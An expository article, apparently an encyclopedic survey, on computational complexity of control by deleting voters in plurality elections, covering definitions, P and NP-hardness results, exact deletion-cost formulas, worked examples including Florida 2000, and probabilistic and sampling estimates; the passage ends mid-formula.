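# How many voters must be deleted to change a plurality election, and how hard it is to compute

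## The attacker, the election and the question

Control by deleting voters is an attack in which someone changes who wins an election by removing voters, without altering the remaining votes. Researchers in computational social choice, which applies computer science to voting and other collective decisions, study how to compute the smallest number of voters the attacker must remove, given the votes. The simplest case is plurality, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate named most often wins. A candidate c's score, written s_c, is the number of votes c receives.

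Under plurality, a computer can find the smallest number of removals in little more time than it needs to count the ballots. The hardness results concern variants in which voters have both a weight and a price, the attacker can delete voters only in groups, voters are linked in networks, or the election uses a rule other than plurality.

The model abstracts some familiar practices. Officials can purge eligible people from the voter rolls or close polling places, and a campaign can discourage a rival's supporters until some of them stay at home. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, mention alleged voter suppression by independent groups, and a lecturer who hands out course-evaluation forms on a day when some dissatisfied students are away. When the voters are computer programs, a denial-of-service attack that delays some of their votes has the same effect. Most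 authors call the attacker "the chair", because the person who runs an election has the best opportunity to tamper with it, but the mathematics is the same for an outsider.

*Optimally Protecting Elections* points out that research on control usually deals with individual voters, whereas in practice an official who closes a polling place shuts out everyone who votes there. Removing voters in groups is a different and harder problem.

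Control also differs from bribery. Faliszewski and Rothe (2016), in *Control and Bribery in Voting*, distinguish the two by whether the attack changes the structure of the election. A chair who exerts control changes who takes part, while a briber keeps the same candidates and voters but pays voters to change their votes. In a third kind of attack, manipulation, voters themselves cast insincere votes to get a better result.

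### The problem stated exactly

An election, written (C, V), has two parts: the candidates, who form a finite set C, and the votes, one for each voter, which together make up V. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, give the current standard definitions, which apply to any voting rule. The input is an election (C, V), a designated candidate p and a whole number k, the most voters the attacker may delete. There are two yes/no questions:

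- **Constructive control by deleting voters:** can the attacker make p a winner by deleting at most k votes from V?
- **Destructive control by deleting voters:** can the attacker make p not a winner by deleting at most k votes from V?

"A winner" leaves room for ties, and authors handle these in two ways. In the co-winner model, also called the nonunique-winner model, sharing first place counts as winning. In the unique-winner model only sole first place counts, so a destructive attacker succeeds as soon as someone draws level with p. Suppose ten voters choose a club president, and Adler gets five votes, Bloom three and Costa two. The attacker then needs the following numbers of deletions:

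| Attacker's aim | Co-winner model | Unique-winner model |
|---|---|---|
| Make Bloom win | 2 | 3 |
| Make Costa win | 4 | 6 |
| Stop Adler from winning | 3 | 2 |

Deleting two of Adler's supporters leaves Adler and Bloom tied with three votes each. The tie makes Bloom a winner in the co-winner model and stops Adler from winning in the unique-winner model. Constructive control therefore takes more deletions in the unique-winner model than in the co-winner model, and destructive control takes fewer, so readers need to know which model a paper uses to interpret the number of deletions it reports.

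The numbers in the table are deletion costs. The deletion cost, written k*, is the size of the smallest set of voters whose removal achieves the attacker's aim. In symbols, for the constructive case,

k* = min { |D| : D ⊆ V and p wins the election (C, V − D) },

where |D| is the number of voters in D. For the destructive case, "p wins" becomes "p does not win".

A fast method for the yes/no problem also solves the minimisation problem quickly. Because the attacker may delete *at most* k voters, the answer is no for every k below k* and yes from k* upwards. Binary search can therefore find k* by repeatedly testing the middle value of the remaining range and discarding the half that the answer rules out. With a million voters, twenty tests are enough. The attacker also needs to know which voters to delete, and for plurality the same easy calculation supplies that list.

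Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that under any voting rule, constructive and destructive control are different problems. Their answers differ in an election with one candidate, one vote and k = 0, where the attacker can do nothing. If the rule elects the candidate, the constructive answer is yes and the destructive answer is no. If it elects nobody, the answers are reversed.

All these definitions assume that the attacker knows how every voter votes before deciding whom to delete. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this assumption partly as realistic, at least for small electorates. In a computer science department, they write, after endless discussions most people know where everyone stands. They also argue that full information is a special case of more general models, so a proof that the problem is hard under full information applies to any model that includes this case. Fast methods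 do not carry over in the same way, because a method that needs every vote may be useless to an attacker who has only an opinion poll. This matters a good deal for plurality, where the results that favor the attacker are fast methods that assume full information.

### Where the question came from

The study of control grew out of an attempt to protect elections. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, exhibited a voting rule under which finding the winner is easy, but a voter who wants to exploit knowledge of the others' preferences faces a computationally hard problem. In 1992 the same three authors moved from dishonest voters to dishonest organisers, in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, and proposed computational difficulty as a defence there as well. If working out whom to delete takes too long, the organiser may never find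 the attack. (How much protection this gives a real election is disputed.)

They examined seven types of control, including adding and deleting voters and adding and deleting candidates, under plurality and Condorcet voting. Under Condorcet voting, a candidate wins by beating each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, and there may be no winner. When the chair deletes voters, the chair's problem is easy under plurality and hard under Condorcet voting.

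The 1992 paper covered only constructive control. Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the destructive counterpart of all fourteen cases, as well as approval voting, in which each voter says yes or no to every candidate. They argued that even if a rational chair would rather choose the winner than block someone, blocking may be feasible where choosing is not. This is true of deleting voters under Condorcet voting, where the constructive problem is hard and the destructive one is easy, though under plurality both are easy.

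### What "easy" and "hard" mean

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as n or n² for an input of length n. Checking who won a plurality election is in P because it takes only one pass through the ballots. Control by deleting voters under plurality is also in P.

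Under plurality, voters who name the same candidate are interchangeable, so only the number deleted from each candidate's supporters matters. A computer therefore doesn't have to try every possible set of voters, which would be infeasible because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick just ten voters out of a thousand.

NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Voter deletion is in NP for every rule whose winners can be computed in polynomial time, because the list of voters to delete serves as the proof. A computer can remove those voters, recount, and check whether p won. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists expect the reverse to be false, but this question, known as the P versus NP problem, was still open in early December 2026.

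*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the gap with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. This is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP itself.

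A simple reduction, a way of using a solution to one problem to solve another, connects the two kinds of control. If a voting rule always elects somebody, k deletions can stop p from winning alone exactly when they can make some other candidate a winner, ties allowed. Testing each of the other candidates in this way answers the question for p. For any such rule, a fast algorithm for constructive control in the co-winner model therefore gives a fast algorithm for destructive control in the unique-winner model.

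To prove a new problem NP-hard, one reduces in the other direction, from a problem already known to be hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues did this for a chair who deletes *candidates* from a plurality election, where the voters' full rankings come into play because a vote passes to the next candidate on the voter's list. They started from Hitting Set, an NP-complete problem. Given a list of sets and a number k, can one choose at most k elements so that every set contains at least one of them? (For instance: can k interpreters cover every language on a list, if each language comes with the set of people who speak it?)

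Their construction turns each element into a candidate and adds a front-runner, whom the chair wants to stop, and a rival. For each element, two voters rank that element's candidate first and the rival second, so deleting the candidate gives the rival two votes. For each set, a block of 2(k + 1) voters rank the members of the set first and the front-runner next, so if the chair deletes every member, the whole block goes to the front-runner. The vote totals are chosen so that the rival overtakes the front-runner only if at most k element candidates remain and they include at least one member of every set. A fast algorithm for choosing which candidates to delete would therefore solve Hitting Set. A chair who deletes voters under plurality doesn't face this difficulty, because removing a voter takes one vote from one candidate and gives nothing to anybody else.

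Explaining NP-hardness as a need for exponential time overstates it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a separate conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so the meaning of NP-hardness hasn't changed. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory, so it doesn't help an attacker in practice.

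### Immune, vulnerable, resistant

In the literature on control, a voting rule is immune to a type of control if the chair cannot achieve the aim that way in any election. For example, Condorcet voting is immune to constructive control by adding candidates, because a candidate who fails to beat someone head to head will still fail after more rivals enter. A rule that is not immune is vulnerable if the chair's yes/no problem is in P and resistant if that problem is NP-hard. The survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) lists plurality as vulnerable to both constructive and destructive control by deleting voters.

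"Vulnerable" is a technical term that describes how hard an attack is to compute. Plurality is vulnerable because a computer can quickly find the smallest successful attack, even if that attack requires deleting a large share of the electorate, as it may after a landslide.

Scoring rules award points according to a candidate's place on each ballot. In *Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules Under Manipulative Electoral Actions*, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016) found that constructive control by deleting voters is easy for a short list of these rules, including plurality, and hard for all the rest. Other versions of the problem keep plurality but change the attacker's costs. *Coalition Tactics* (2026), for instance, sets a price for deleting each voter and gives the attacker a budget.

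### Finer measures of difficulty

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable when some part of the input is small, as the number of candidates in an election usually is. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, for a chosen quantity t if an algorithm solves it in time f(t) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the input. The function f may grow very fast, but it depends only on t. Foucaud (2026) uses the same definition in *Double-exponential lower bounds for graph identification problems*. With t = 10 candidates and n = 1,000,000 voters, an algorithm that takes 2ᵗ × n steps needs about a billion, which a computer can do in seconds, while one that takes nᵗ steps needs 10⁶⁰, which no computer could finish.

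W[1]-hardness and W[2]-hardness are evidence that a problem has no FPT algorithm. The clique problem is W[1]-hard when t is the size of the group, and Hitting Set is W[2]-hard when t is the number of elements one may choose. To show that another problem is W[1]-hard, one reduces clique to it in a way that keeps the chosen quantity small. This falls short of proof because it rests on the conjecture that clique has no FPT algorithm. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that conjecture, but it has been refuted and so no longer supports it. The refutation does not by itself give an FPT algorithm for clique.

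Another way around NP-hardness is to accept an answer that may not be optimal. An algorithm for a minimisation problem has approximation ratio r if its answer is never more than r times the true minimum. If the minimum is 10 deletions, an attacker using an algorithm with ratio 2 deletes at most 20 voters.

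## Calculating the smallest number of deletions exactly

To make p win a plurality election, an attacker who can only delete voters has to bring down every rival who is level with p or ahead. The deletion cost is the total number of votes this takes. If p must win alone, it is

k* = Σ max(0, s_r − s_p + 1),

where the sum runs over all of p's rivals r. If a shared first place is enough, the "+ 1" disappears. Taking the maximum with 0 ensures that a rival who already trails p adds nothing to the sum.

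Suppose 135 people vote, and a gets 45 votes, b gets 40, p gets 30 and c gets 20. For p to win alone, no rival may keep more than 29 votes.

| Rival | Votes | Most votes the rival may keep | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45 | 29 | 16 |
| b | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| c | 20 | 29 | 0 |

Making p the sole winner takes 16 + 11 = 27 deletions. For a shared win, a and b may keep 30 votes each, so 15 + 10 = 25 deletions are enough. The difference always equals the number of rivals who start level with p or ahead, because a sole win requires deleting one extra vote from each of them.

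### Why no smaller set works

Suppose deleting a set of voters makes p the sole winner, and the set includes some of p's own supporters. Restoring those supporters raises p's score and changes nobody else's, so p still wins with fewer deletions. A smallest successful set therefore contains none of p's supporters, and p finishes with exactly s_p votes.

Each rival r must then finish with at most s_p − 1 votes. If r has more than that, the attacker must delete at least s_r − s_p + 1 of r's supporters; otherwise the attacker need not delete any. Each voter names only one candidate, so deleting one rival's supporter does not lower another rival's score. The total number of deletions must therefore be at least the sum of these minimums over all rivals.

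The attacker can also achieve the sum, by deleting exactly the required number of supporters from each rival. This needs p to have at least one vote, since a rival cannot finish with fewer than zero. (Where one vote supports several candidates, as in approval voting, a single deletion can lower several rivals together and the deficits no longer add up.)

*On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) credits Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick with solving the problem by a simple greedy strategy. One such strategy is to repeatedly delete a supporter of whichever rival has the most votes until p leads. Every deletion is necessary, so this method also stops after 27 deletions in the example.

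### Counting the voters who stay

Subtracting the voters who may stay from the whole electorate gives the same number. Let n be the number of voters. All s_p of p's supporters stay, and each rival keeps either all of their own supporters or s_p − 1 of them, whichever is fewer. Hence

k* = n − s_p − Σ min(s_r, s_p − 1).

In the example this is 135 − 30 − (29 + 29 + 20) = 27.

This form gives bounds for an attacker who knows p's score and the turnout but not how the other votes divide. If there are m candidates, the m − 1 rivals can keep at most (m − 1)(s_p − 1) votes between them, so

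k* ≥ n − m·s_p + m − 1.

(A negative result just means that the bound is zero.) The cost is highest when one rival holds all the other votes, because then only s_p − 1 of them can stay. This gives

k* ≤ max(0, n − 2s_p + 1).

If p has 30 of 135 votes and faces three rivals, p needs at least 18 deletions to win and at most 76. The minimum applies when the rivals have 35 votes each, and the maximum when one of them has all 105. In a three-way race with 100 voters, a candidate with ten votes needs between 72 and 81 deletions, so a weak candidate needs many deletions however the other votes are split.

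Another upper limit is n − s_p, the number of deletions that leaves only p's supporters. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, observe that plurality can be defined by this number, as the rule that elects whoever would become every remaining voter's favourite after the fewest deletions. Calculating k* for each candidate also ranks them in the order of their votes. In the example, k* is 0 for a, 6 for b, 27 for p and 58 for c. It rises steeply for candidates with fewer votes because they have more rivals ahead of them and trail each one by more.

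### How long the calculation takes

A computer counts the ballots in one pass and then does one subtraction for each rival. To choose the voters, it goes through the ballots again and marks each rival's supporters for deletion until it reaches that rival's quota, here 16 for a and 11 for b. The running time is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of ballots and candidates. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a rule *certifiably vulnerable* when a polynomial-time method produces a smallest attack, as this one does, instead of only determining whether an attack can succeed.

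Whether the running time is linear depends on how the input records the votes. Hemaspaandra and colleagues assume a list of ballots, one per voter, and explicitly exclude tallies written as binary numbers. A tally is far shorter, since a million identical ballots take up a million lines but the number 1,000,000 has only twenty binary digits. A method that deletes voters one by one could therefore need exponentially many steps relative to the tally's length.

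In *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016) studied election problems whose input lists each distinct vote once, with a count, as the online election data library PrefLib does. They found that greedy methods usually remain fast if they handle identical voters together. The plurality formula already does this, because it removes sixteen supporters of candidate a in one subtraction. Plurality deletion therefore stays in P when the vote totals are written in binary. The answer must then be the number of supporters to delete for each rival, because a list of voters could be exponentially longer than the input.

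Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra also proved that deleting voters is in P for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates, even when the vote counts are written in binary. Their method uses one whole-number variable for each possible ranking of the candidates, so five candidates require 120 variables. Each variable is the number of voters with that ranking whom the attacker deletes. The conditions for p to win are linear inequalities in these variables, and Lenstra's method solves such systems in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed. Under plurality only the first name on a ballot matters, so the formula does not need this method and works for any number of candidates.

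Recording identical votes as a binary count, instead of listing each vote, can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra constructed an artificial rule under which a candidate wins by receiving exactly half of all approvals. Under this rule, choosing which candidates to add is easy for the chair when votes are listed but NP-complete when they are counted in binary, because the chair has to find numbers that add up to an exact target. They found no natural problem in which this happens. Counts are easier to handle than weights, since an attacker can delete five of sixteen identical voters but cannot delete part of one voter whose vote has weight sixteen.

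### Stopping a candidate from winning

Destructive control requires far fewer deletions in the example. To stop a from winning alone, the attacker needs only one rival to tie with a, and b is five votes behind. Deleting five of a's supporters leaves a and b with 40 votes each.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that this method always gives the minimum, and call it a "dumb greedy" algorithm. It works as follows for a candidate whom the attacker wants to stop:

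1. If the candidate has no rivals, report that control is impossible.
2. If the candidate is not the sole winner to begin with, delete nobody.
3. If no rival has any votes, report that control is impossible.
4. Otherwise find the rival with the most votes, and delete as many of the leading candidate's supporters as it takes to make the two level.

To see why fewer deletions can't succeed, consider the gap between a and any one rival. Deleting a supporter of a narrows it by one, deleting a supporter of that rival widens it by one, and deleting anyone else leaves it unchanged. The attacker therefore needs at least as many deletions as there are votes in the gap. The runner-up has the smallest gap, so the cost of stopping a sole win is

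k* = s_a − s_b,

where b is the runner-up. Stopping a from winning even jointly takes one more deletion, or six in the example, which leaves a with 39 votes and b with 40.

The reduction to constructive control gives the same answer but takes more steps. Candidate b needs 5 deletions to share the win, p needs 25 and c needs 55, so the minimum is 5. An attacker who only wants a to lose can choose the replacement that needs the fewest deletions, but making p win also requires deleting some of b's voters.

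### Adding voters and changing votes

An attacker with other powers would need fewer people to make p win the same election.

| Action | p wins alone | p at least shares first place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete voters | 27 | 25 |
| Add voters who support p | 16 | 15 |
| Change existing votes to p | 9 | 9 |

Adding a supporter of p narrows p's gap to every rival at once, so the attacker only has to cover the largest deficit. The sixteen new votes that take p past a also take p past b. Deleting a rival's voter narrows the gap to that rival alone, so the attacker has to cover the two deficits separately. The smallest number of voters to add is therefore the *maximum* of the terms max(0, s_r − s_p + 1) over all rivals r, while the smallest number to delete is their *sum*.

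A changed vote does more still. When a supporter of a switches to p, the gap between them narrows by two and the gap between p and every other rival narrows by one. After x changes p has s_p + x votes, so x changes are enough for a sole win exactly when

Σ max(0, s_r − s_p − x + 1) ≤ x.

The left side is the number of votes that the rivals still have to lose once p's score has risen. With x = 8, p would have 38 votes, and a would have to lose 8 votes and b 3, for a total of 11, which is more than the eight changes available. With x = 9, p has 39 votes, and a has to lose 7 votes and b 2, for a total of nine, which is exactly the number of changes available. Eight changes aren't enough for a shared win either, since a would still have to lose 7 votes and b 2.

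Faliszewski and colleagues gave a greedy method for this kind of bribery that needs no formula. It repeatedly picks a current winner, switches one of that candidate's supporters to p, and checks whether p has won. In the example, the first five switched voters come from a, which leaves a and b tied at 40, and the last four include two from each.

They also considered a more cautious attacker who changes votes but gives none of them to p, hoping to avoid detection. To put p in first place, alone or tied, this attacker has to move Σ max(0, s_r − s_p) votes away from the stronger candidates. That is 25 in the example, the same number as for deletion. But unlike deleted votes, these have to go to other candidates, and the weaker candidates can receive only Σ max(0, s_p − s_r) votes before they overtake p. In the example, c can receive only ten, so the attack is impossible.

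An attacker who adds voters is limited by the number of unregistered people who would vote the right way. Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore needed a "smart greedy" algorithm for stopping the leader by adding voters. It starts with the runner-up and moves down the list until it finds a rival with enough unregistered supporters to draw level. If b had only three such supporters and p had twenty, the smallest addition that would stop a from winning alone would be fifteen voters for p.

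Real attackers may also combine these actions. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) models an attacker who can add, delete and bribe voters, with either a separate limit on each action or one limit on the total. Suppose the attacker can find only six more supporters of p. Adding them raises p to 36 votes, 10 behind a and 5 behind b, so the attacker must also delete fifteen voters. The attack takes 21 actions, compared with 16 for adding alone and 27 for deleting alone.

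### Candidates without votes and elections without voters

The formula applies only when p has at least one vote. If p has none, deletion cannot make p the sole winner, because no rival can have fewer than zero votes. The formula then gives n + m − 1, which is more than the number of voters whenever p has a rival, so a program that uses it should treat any answer above n as "impossible".

If p has no votes, the formula gives n, so the attacker must delete every voter, which leaves all candidates tied at zero. Whether p then shares the win depends on how the rules treat an election with no voters. *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2015) uses the co-winner model and counts this tie as a win for p, so under any scoring rule the attacker can always make p a winner by deleting every voter. This is convenient in theory because it guarantees that a solution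 exists, but a real election with no voters would presumably not be valid.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues treat the same case differently in the third step of their destructive method. If only the leader has votes, they report that control is impossible. But under their definition of plurality, every candidate with the highest score wins. Deleting all the voters would therefore leave every candidate tied at zero, and the leader would no longer win alone. Their answer is correct only if at least one voter must remain, so anyone who programs the method should decide whether all voters may be deleted and state that choice.

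### Ties

Many elections have a rule for breaking ties, and then neither the sole-win nor the shared-win cost need be exactly right. Suppose the rule is a fixed order of candidates, in which the tied candidate who comes earliest wins. The attacker has to push a rival strictly below p if the rival comes before p in the order, but only level with p otherwise. The cost becomes

k* = Σ max(0, s_r − s_p + t_r),

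where t_r is 1 if r comes before p and 0 if r comes after. If b comes before p and a comes after, the attacker needs 15 deletions from a and 11 from b, or 26 in total.

If ties are broken by drawing lots, the number of deletions needed depends on how much risk the attacker will accept. Twenty-five deletions leave a, b and p tied, so p has a one in three chance of winning. A twenty-sixth removes either a or b from the tie and raises p's chance to one half, and a twenty-seventh makes p's victory certain.

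In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski and colleagues prefer the co-winner model because they think the unique-winner model mixes questions about tie-breaking with questions about control. Under plurality, the smallest number of deletions needed in the two models differs by at most the number of rivals. Ties matter far more in another attack, studied by Hemaspaandra and colleagues, where the chair splits the voters into two groups and the groups' winners meet in a final. Under plurality, this problem is easy for the chair if a tie in a group eliminates all the tied candidates, and NP-complete if they all go through.

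Published numbers can also differ by one because of how authors state the problem. For the destructive aim in the unique-winner model, the multimode paper refers in one sentence to blocking any win, including a tied one, but its formal definition refers to blocking a sole win. For candidate a, the first takes six deletions and the second takes five. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, add one to the number of deletions to avoid dividing by zero in elections that p already wins, so they would give the attack with 27 deletions a value of 28.

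### Mistaking the winner's margin for the deletion cost

Making p the sole winner requires deleting enough voters to put every other candidate below p. The winner's margin, which news reports usually give, is therefore not enough to calculate the number of deletions. In the example, a leads p by 15 votes, but deleting 16 of a's supporters makes b the winner, with 40 votes to p's 30.

The smallest number of deletions equals the margin plus one only when the winner is the only rival with at least as many votes as p. This is always true in a two-candidate election that p hasn't already won. With three or more candidates, the margin plus one is only a lower bound, and the number of deletions needed can be up to m − 1 times as large. It reaches that limit when all the rivals are tied for first place.

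Florida's 2000 presidential election shows how far apart the two numbers can be. The US Federal Election Commission's *2000 Presidential General Election Results* lists the official totals in the state as 2,912,790 votes for George W. Bush, 2,912,253 for Al Gore, 97,488 for Ralph Nader and 40,579 for nine other candidates combined, out of 5,963,110.

Only Bush finished ahead of Gore, by 537 votes. Gore's deletion cost for a sole win is therefore 538, about one ballot in every 11,000. For Nader, the attacker has to bring both leading candidates down to 97,487 votes:

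- Bush must lose 2,912,790 − 97,487 = 2,815,303 votes.
- Gore must lose 2,912,253 − 97,487 = 2,814,766 votes.

The total is 5,630,069 deletions, or 94.4% of everyone who voted. Bush's margin over Nader was only about half that, and deleting that many Bush supporters would have given the state to Gore.

| Votes needed for a sole win in Florida | Gore | Nader |
|---|---|---|
| Delete voters | 538 | 5,630,069 |
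| Add supporters | 538 | 2,815,303 |
| Change votes to this candidate | 269 | 1,876,690 |

Gore needs as many deletions as additions because he trails only Bush. Changing a Bush vote to a Gore vote closes the gap by two. For Nader, the margin plus one is the number of supporters to *add*, since each new vote would gain on both Bush and Gore. Deletion would take twice as many people and leave an electorate of 333,041.

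## Estimating the number when votes are unknown or still arriving

The formula for the number of voters that must be deleted requires every candidate's exact score, which nobody knows until the count is over. An attacker who plans earlier has only a guess about how people tend to vote, or a sample of ballots, and may have to act while voters are still arriving.

### How the cost grows with the electorate

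Suppose n voters choose between two candidates by tossing fair coins. Each vote moves the gap between the candidates by one in either direction, so the signed gap is a sum of n independent steps of +1 or −1. It has mean 0 and standard deviation √n. By the central limit theorem, the gap behaves for large n like √n · Z, where Z follows the standard normal distribution. Ignoring the sign, the mean size of Z is

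E|Z| = 2 ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

so the mean gap is about √(2n/π). With 10,000 voters this is √6,366, or roughly 80 votes. Stopping whoever is ahead from winning alone therefore takes about 80 deletions on average, and no more than about 258 in 99% of such elections. An attacker who picks a favourite in advance needs only about 40 on average for a shared win, because half the time the favourite is already ahead.

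If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing the first candidate, the expected lead is 0.02n. This grows faster than the random swing of √n and overtakes it at 2,500 voters.

| Voters | Mean gap, fair coins | Share of votes | Mean gap, 51% lean | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 202 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 0.08% | 20,000 | 2% |

The average number of deletions p needs grows with the number of candidates. With m equally popular candidates, the vote gap between p and any one rival has standard deviation √(2n/m). Adding up the leads of the rivals ahead of p gives a mean of about (m − 1)√(n/(πm)) deletions for a shared win, or 85 for 10,000 voters and four candidates. If the candidates have unequal expected shares q_r and p's share is below the highest, the number of deletions is close to n · Σ max(0, q_r − q_p). With a million voters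 who have the same leanings as the 135 in the earlier example, p's backer would have to delete about 185,000.

Xia (2012) proved in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* that the same two growth rates appear under nearly every common voting rule. If the number of candidates is fixed and all votes are drawn independently from one distribution, then, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the number of deletions an attacker needs is zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite because the aim is impossible. (Order √n, written Θ(√n), means between two constant multiples of √n.) Under plurality, the number is of order n when some rival has a higher expected share than p, and zero or of order √n when p ties for the highest expected share.

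An attacker can thus learn the rough size of the task without doing any computation, even under a rule where finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Xia counts this as evidence that computational difficulty is a weak defence. However, the theorem does not determine how large n must be before the pattern appears, and it does not cover some artificial rules. For example, if a candidate needs a lead of at least n^0.75 votes to win, the number of deletions needed in a coin-flip election grows like n^0.75.

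### How likely a given number of deletions is to be enough

An attacker may know how many voters it is possible to remove, but not how close the election will be. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, calculated the probability that an election is close enough for B voters to change the result. For plurality and many other rules it is

Θ(min{B/√n, 1}).

Each additional voter, up to about √n, raises the probability by an amount of order 1/√n. The theorem covers coalitions that change their own votes and attackers who delete up to B votes. For deletion, it counts only elections where the attacker's aim is not already met. Otherwise the probability would stay above a positive constant even for B = 0, because the favoured candidate often wins without any deletions.

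The coin-flip race between two candidates follows the same pattern. With 10,000 voters, the gap is at most 10 votes in about 9% of elections, at most 20 in 17%, and at most 100 in 69%. With a million voters, the gap is at most 10 votes in only 0.9% of elections.

Xia assumes a large n, a fixed number of candidates (at least three), and a fixed order for breaking ties. Voters act independently. An imaginary adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a fixed set, choosing the distributions that make influence most likely. Every distribution in the set must give every ranking a probability above some positive constant, and some average of the distributions must make all rankings equally likely. The second condition lets the adversary arrange a near-tie. If every distribution favoured the same candidate by a fixed amount, near-ties would be exponentially rare.

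Independence is a strong assumption, because real voters watch the same news and talk to one another. Xia therefore considers a second adversary, who may alter a fixed fraction of the votes after seeing them. The probability then stays above a positive constant even for B = 1, since a fixed fraction of n votes exceeds any random gap of order √n when n is large. So the rate B/√n applies to evenly balanced electorates whose members vote independently. Xia quotes the political scientist Hannu Nurmi, who wrote that models with equally likely rankings "are poor proxies of political electorates".

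### Estimating the cost from a sample of ballots

A sample of actual ballots removes the need to guess the distribution. In *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, Dey and Narahari (2015) worked out how many ballots a pollster or auditor must sample to estimate the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of changed votes that would alter the set of winners. Under plurality this is about half the gap between the top two candidates, so stopping the leader from winning alone requires deleting about twice as many voters as the margin.

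Their method draws ballots at random, putting each one back before the next draw. It scales the sample's scores up to the full electorate and halves the gap between the top two. For plurality, they proved that

(12/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

ballots are enough to bring the estimate within εn votes of the true margin with probability at least 1 − δ. The number depends on neither the size of the electorate nor the number of candidates.

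The proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent draws is far from its mean. With this many ballots, all the estimated scores are within εn/2 of the true scores with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimated gap between the top two is then off by at most εn, so the same sample also bounds the number of voters who must be deleted.

An error of at most 10% of the electorate with 99% confidence means ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so the formula gives 1,200 × ln 200, or about 6,358 ballots. (The paper's introduction gives 3,600 for this case, but by the formula, that many ballots provide only 90% confidence.) Suppose 100,000 people vote, and a sample of 6,358 ballots contains 3,815 for a, 1,907 for b and 636 for c. The estimated scores are 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000, each within 5,000 of its true value.

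- **Stopping a from winning alone** takes an estimated 30,000 deletions, and between 20,000 and 40,000 once the error is included.
- **Making c share first place** leaves three equal groups, so it takes n − 3s_c deletions. That is an estimated 70,000, and the error in s_c puts it between 55,000 and 85,000.

The guarantee is conservative, as a normal approximation suggests that about 664 ballots would estimate the gap between two given candidates equally well. But Dey and Narahari also proved that the number of ballots needed grows with 1/ε² for any method, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

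Sampling is therefore least useful when the election is close. In the coin-flip election with 10,000 voters, the average gap is 0.8% of the vote. The formula requires nearly a million draws to guarantee an error no larger than that with 99% confidence, so counting all 10,000 ballots would be easier.

### When chance decides who is missing

Bad weather or a broken-down train also removes voters, but it doesn't pick them to suit a candidate. Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues (2014), in *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections*, studied a forecaster who knows every eligible voter's preference but not who will turn up. They assume that all groups of the same size are equally likely to be absent. The probability that p wins is then

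Σ P(i) · Q(i),

where P(i) is the probability that exactly i voters are absent, and Q(i) is the fraction of all sets of i voters whose removal makes p win. To find Q(i), the forecaster has to count the successful deletion sets, whereas an attacker needs to find only one.

In the club election with five votes for Adler, three for Bloom and two for Costa, a well-chosen set of three deletions makes Bloom the sole winner. Suppose instead that four random members are absent. If all three of Bloom's supporters are present, at least three of Adler's must be missing:

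- Four of Adler's supporters are absent. There are 5 ways to choose them.
- Three of Adler's supporters and one of Costa's are absent. There are 10 × 2 = 20 ways to choose them.

If one of Bloom's supporters is absent, Bloom has only two votes and wins alone only if Adler and Costa keep at most one each. That would take at least five more absences, which is too many. Bloom therefore wins alone in 25 of the 210 possible cases, or 12%.

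A computer can do the same for large electorates without listing the sets. It fixes p's final score at j and goes through the rivals one at a time. Let A(i, t) be the number of ways to delete t voters from the supporters of the first i rivals so that each of those rivals keeps at most j − 1 votes. Then

A(i, t) = Σ C(s_i, d) · A(i − 1, t − d),

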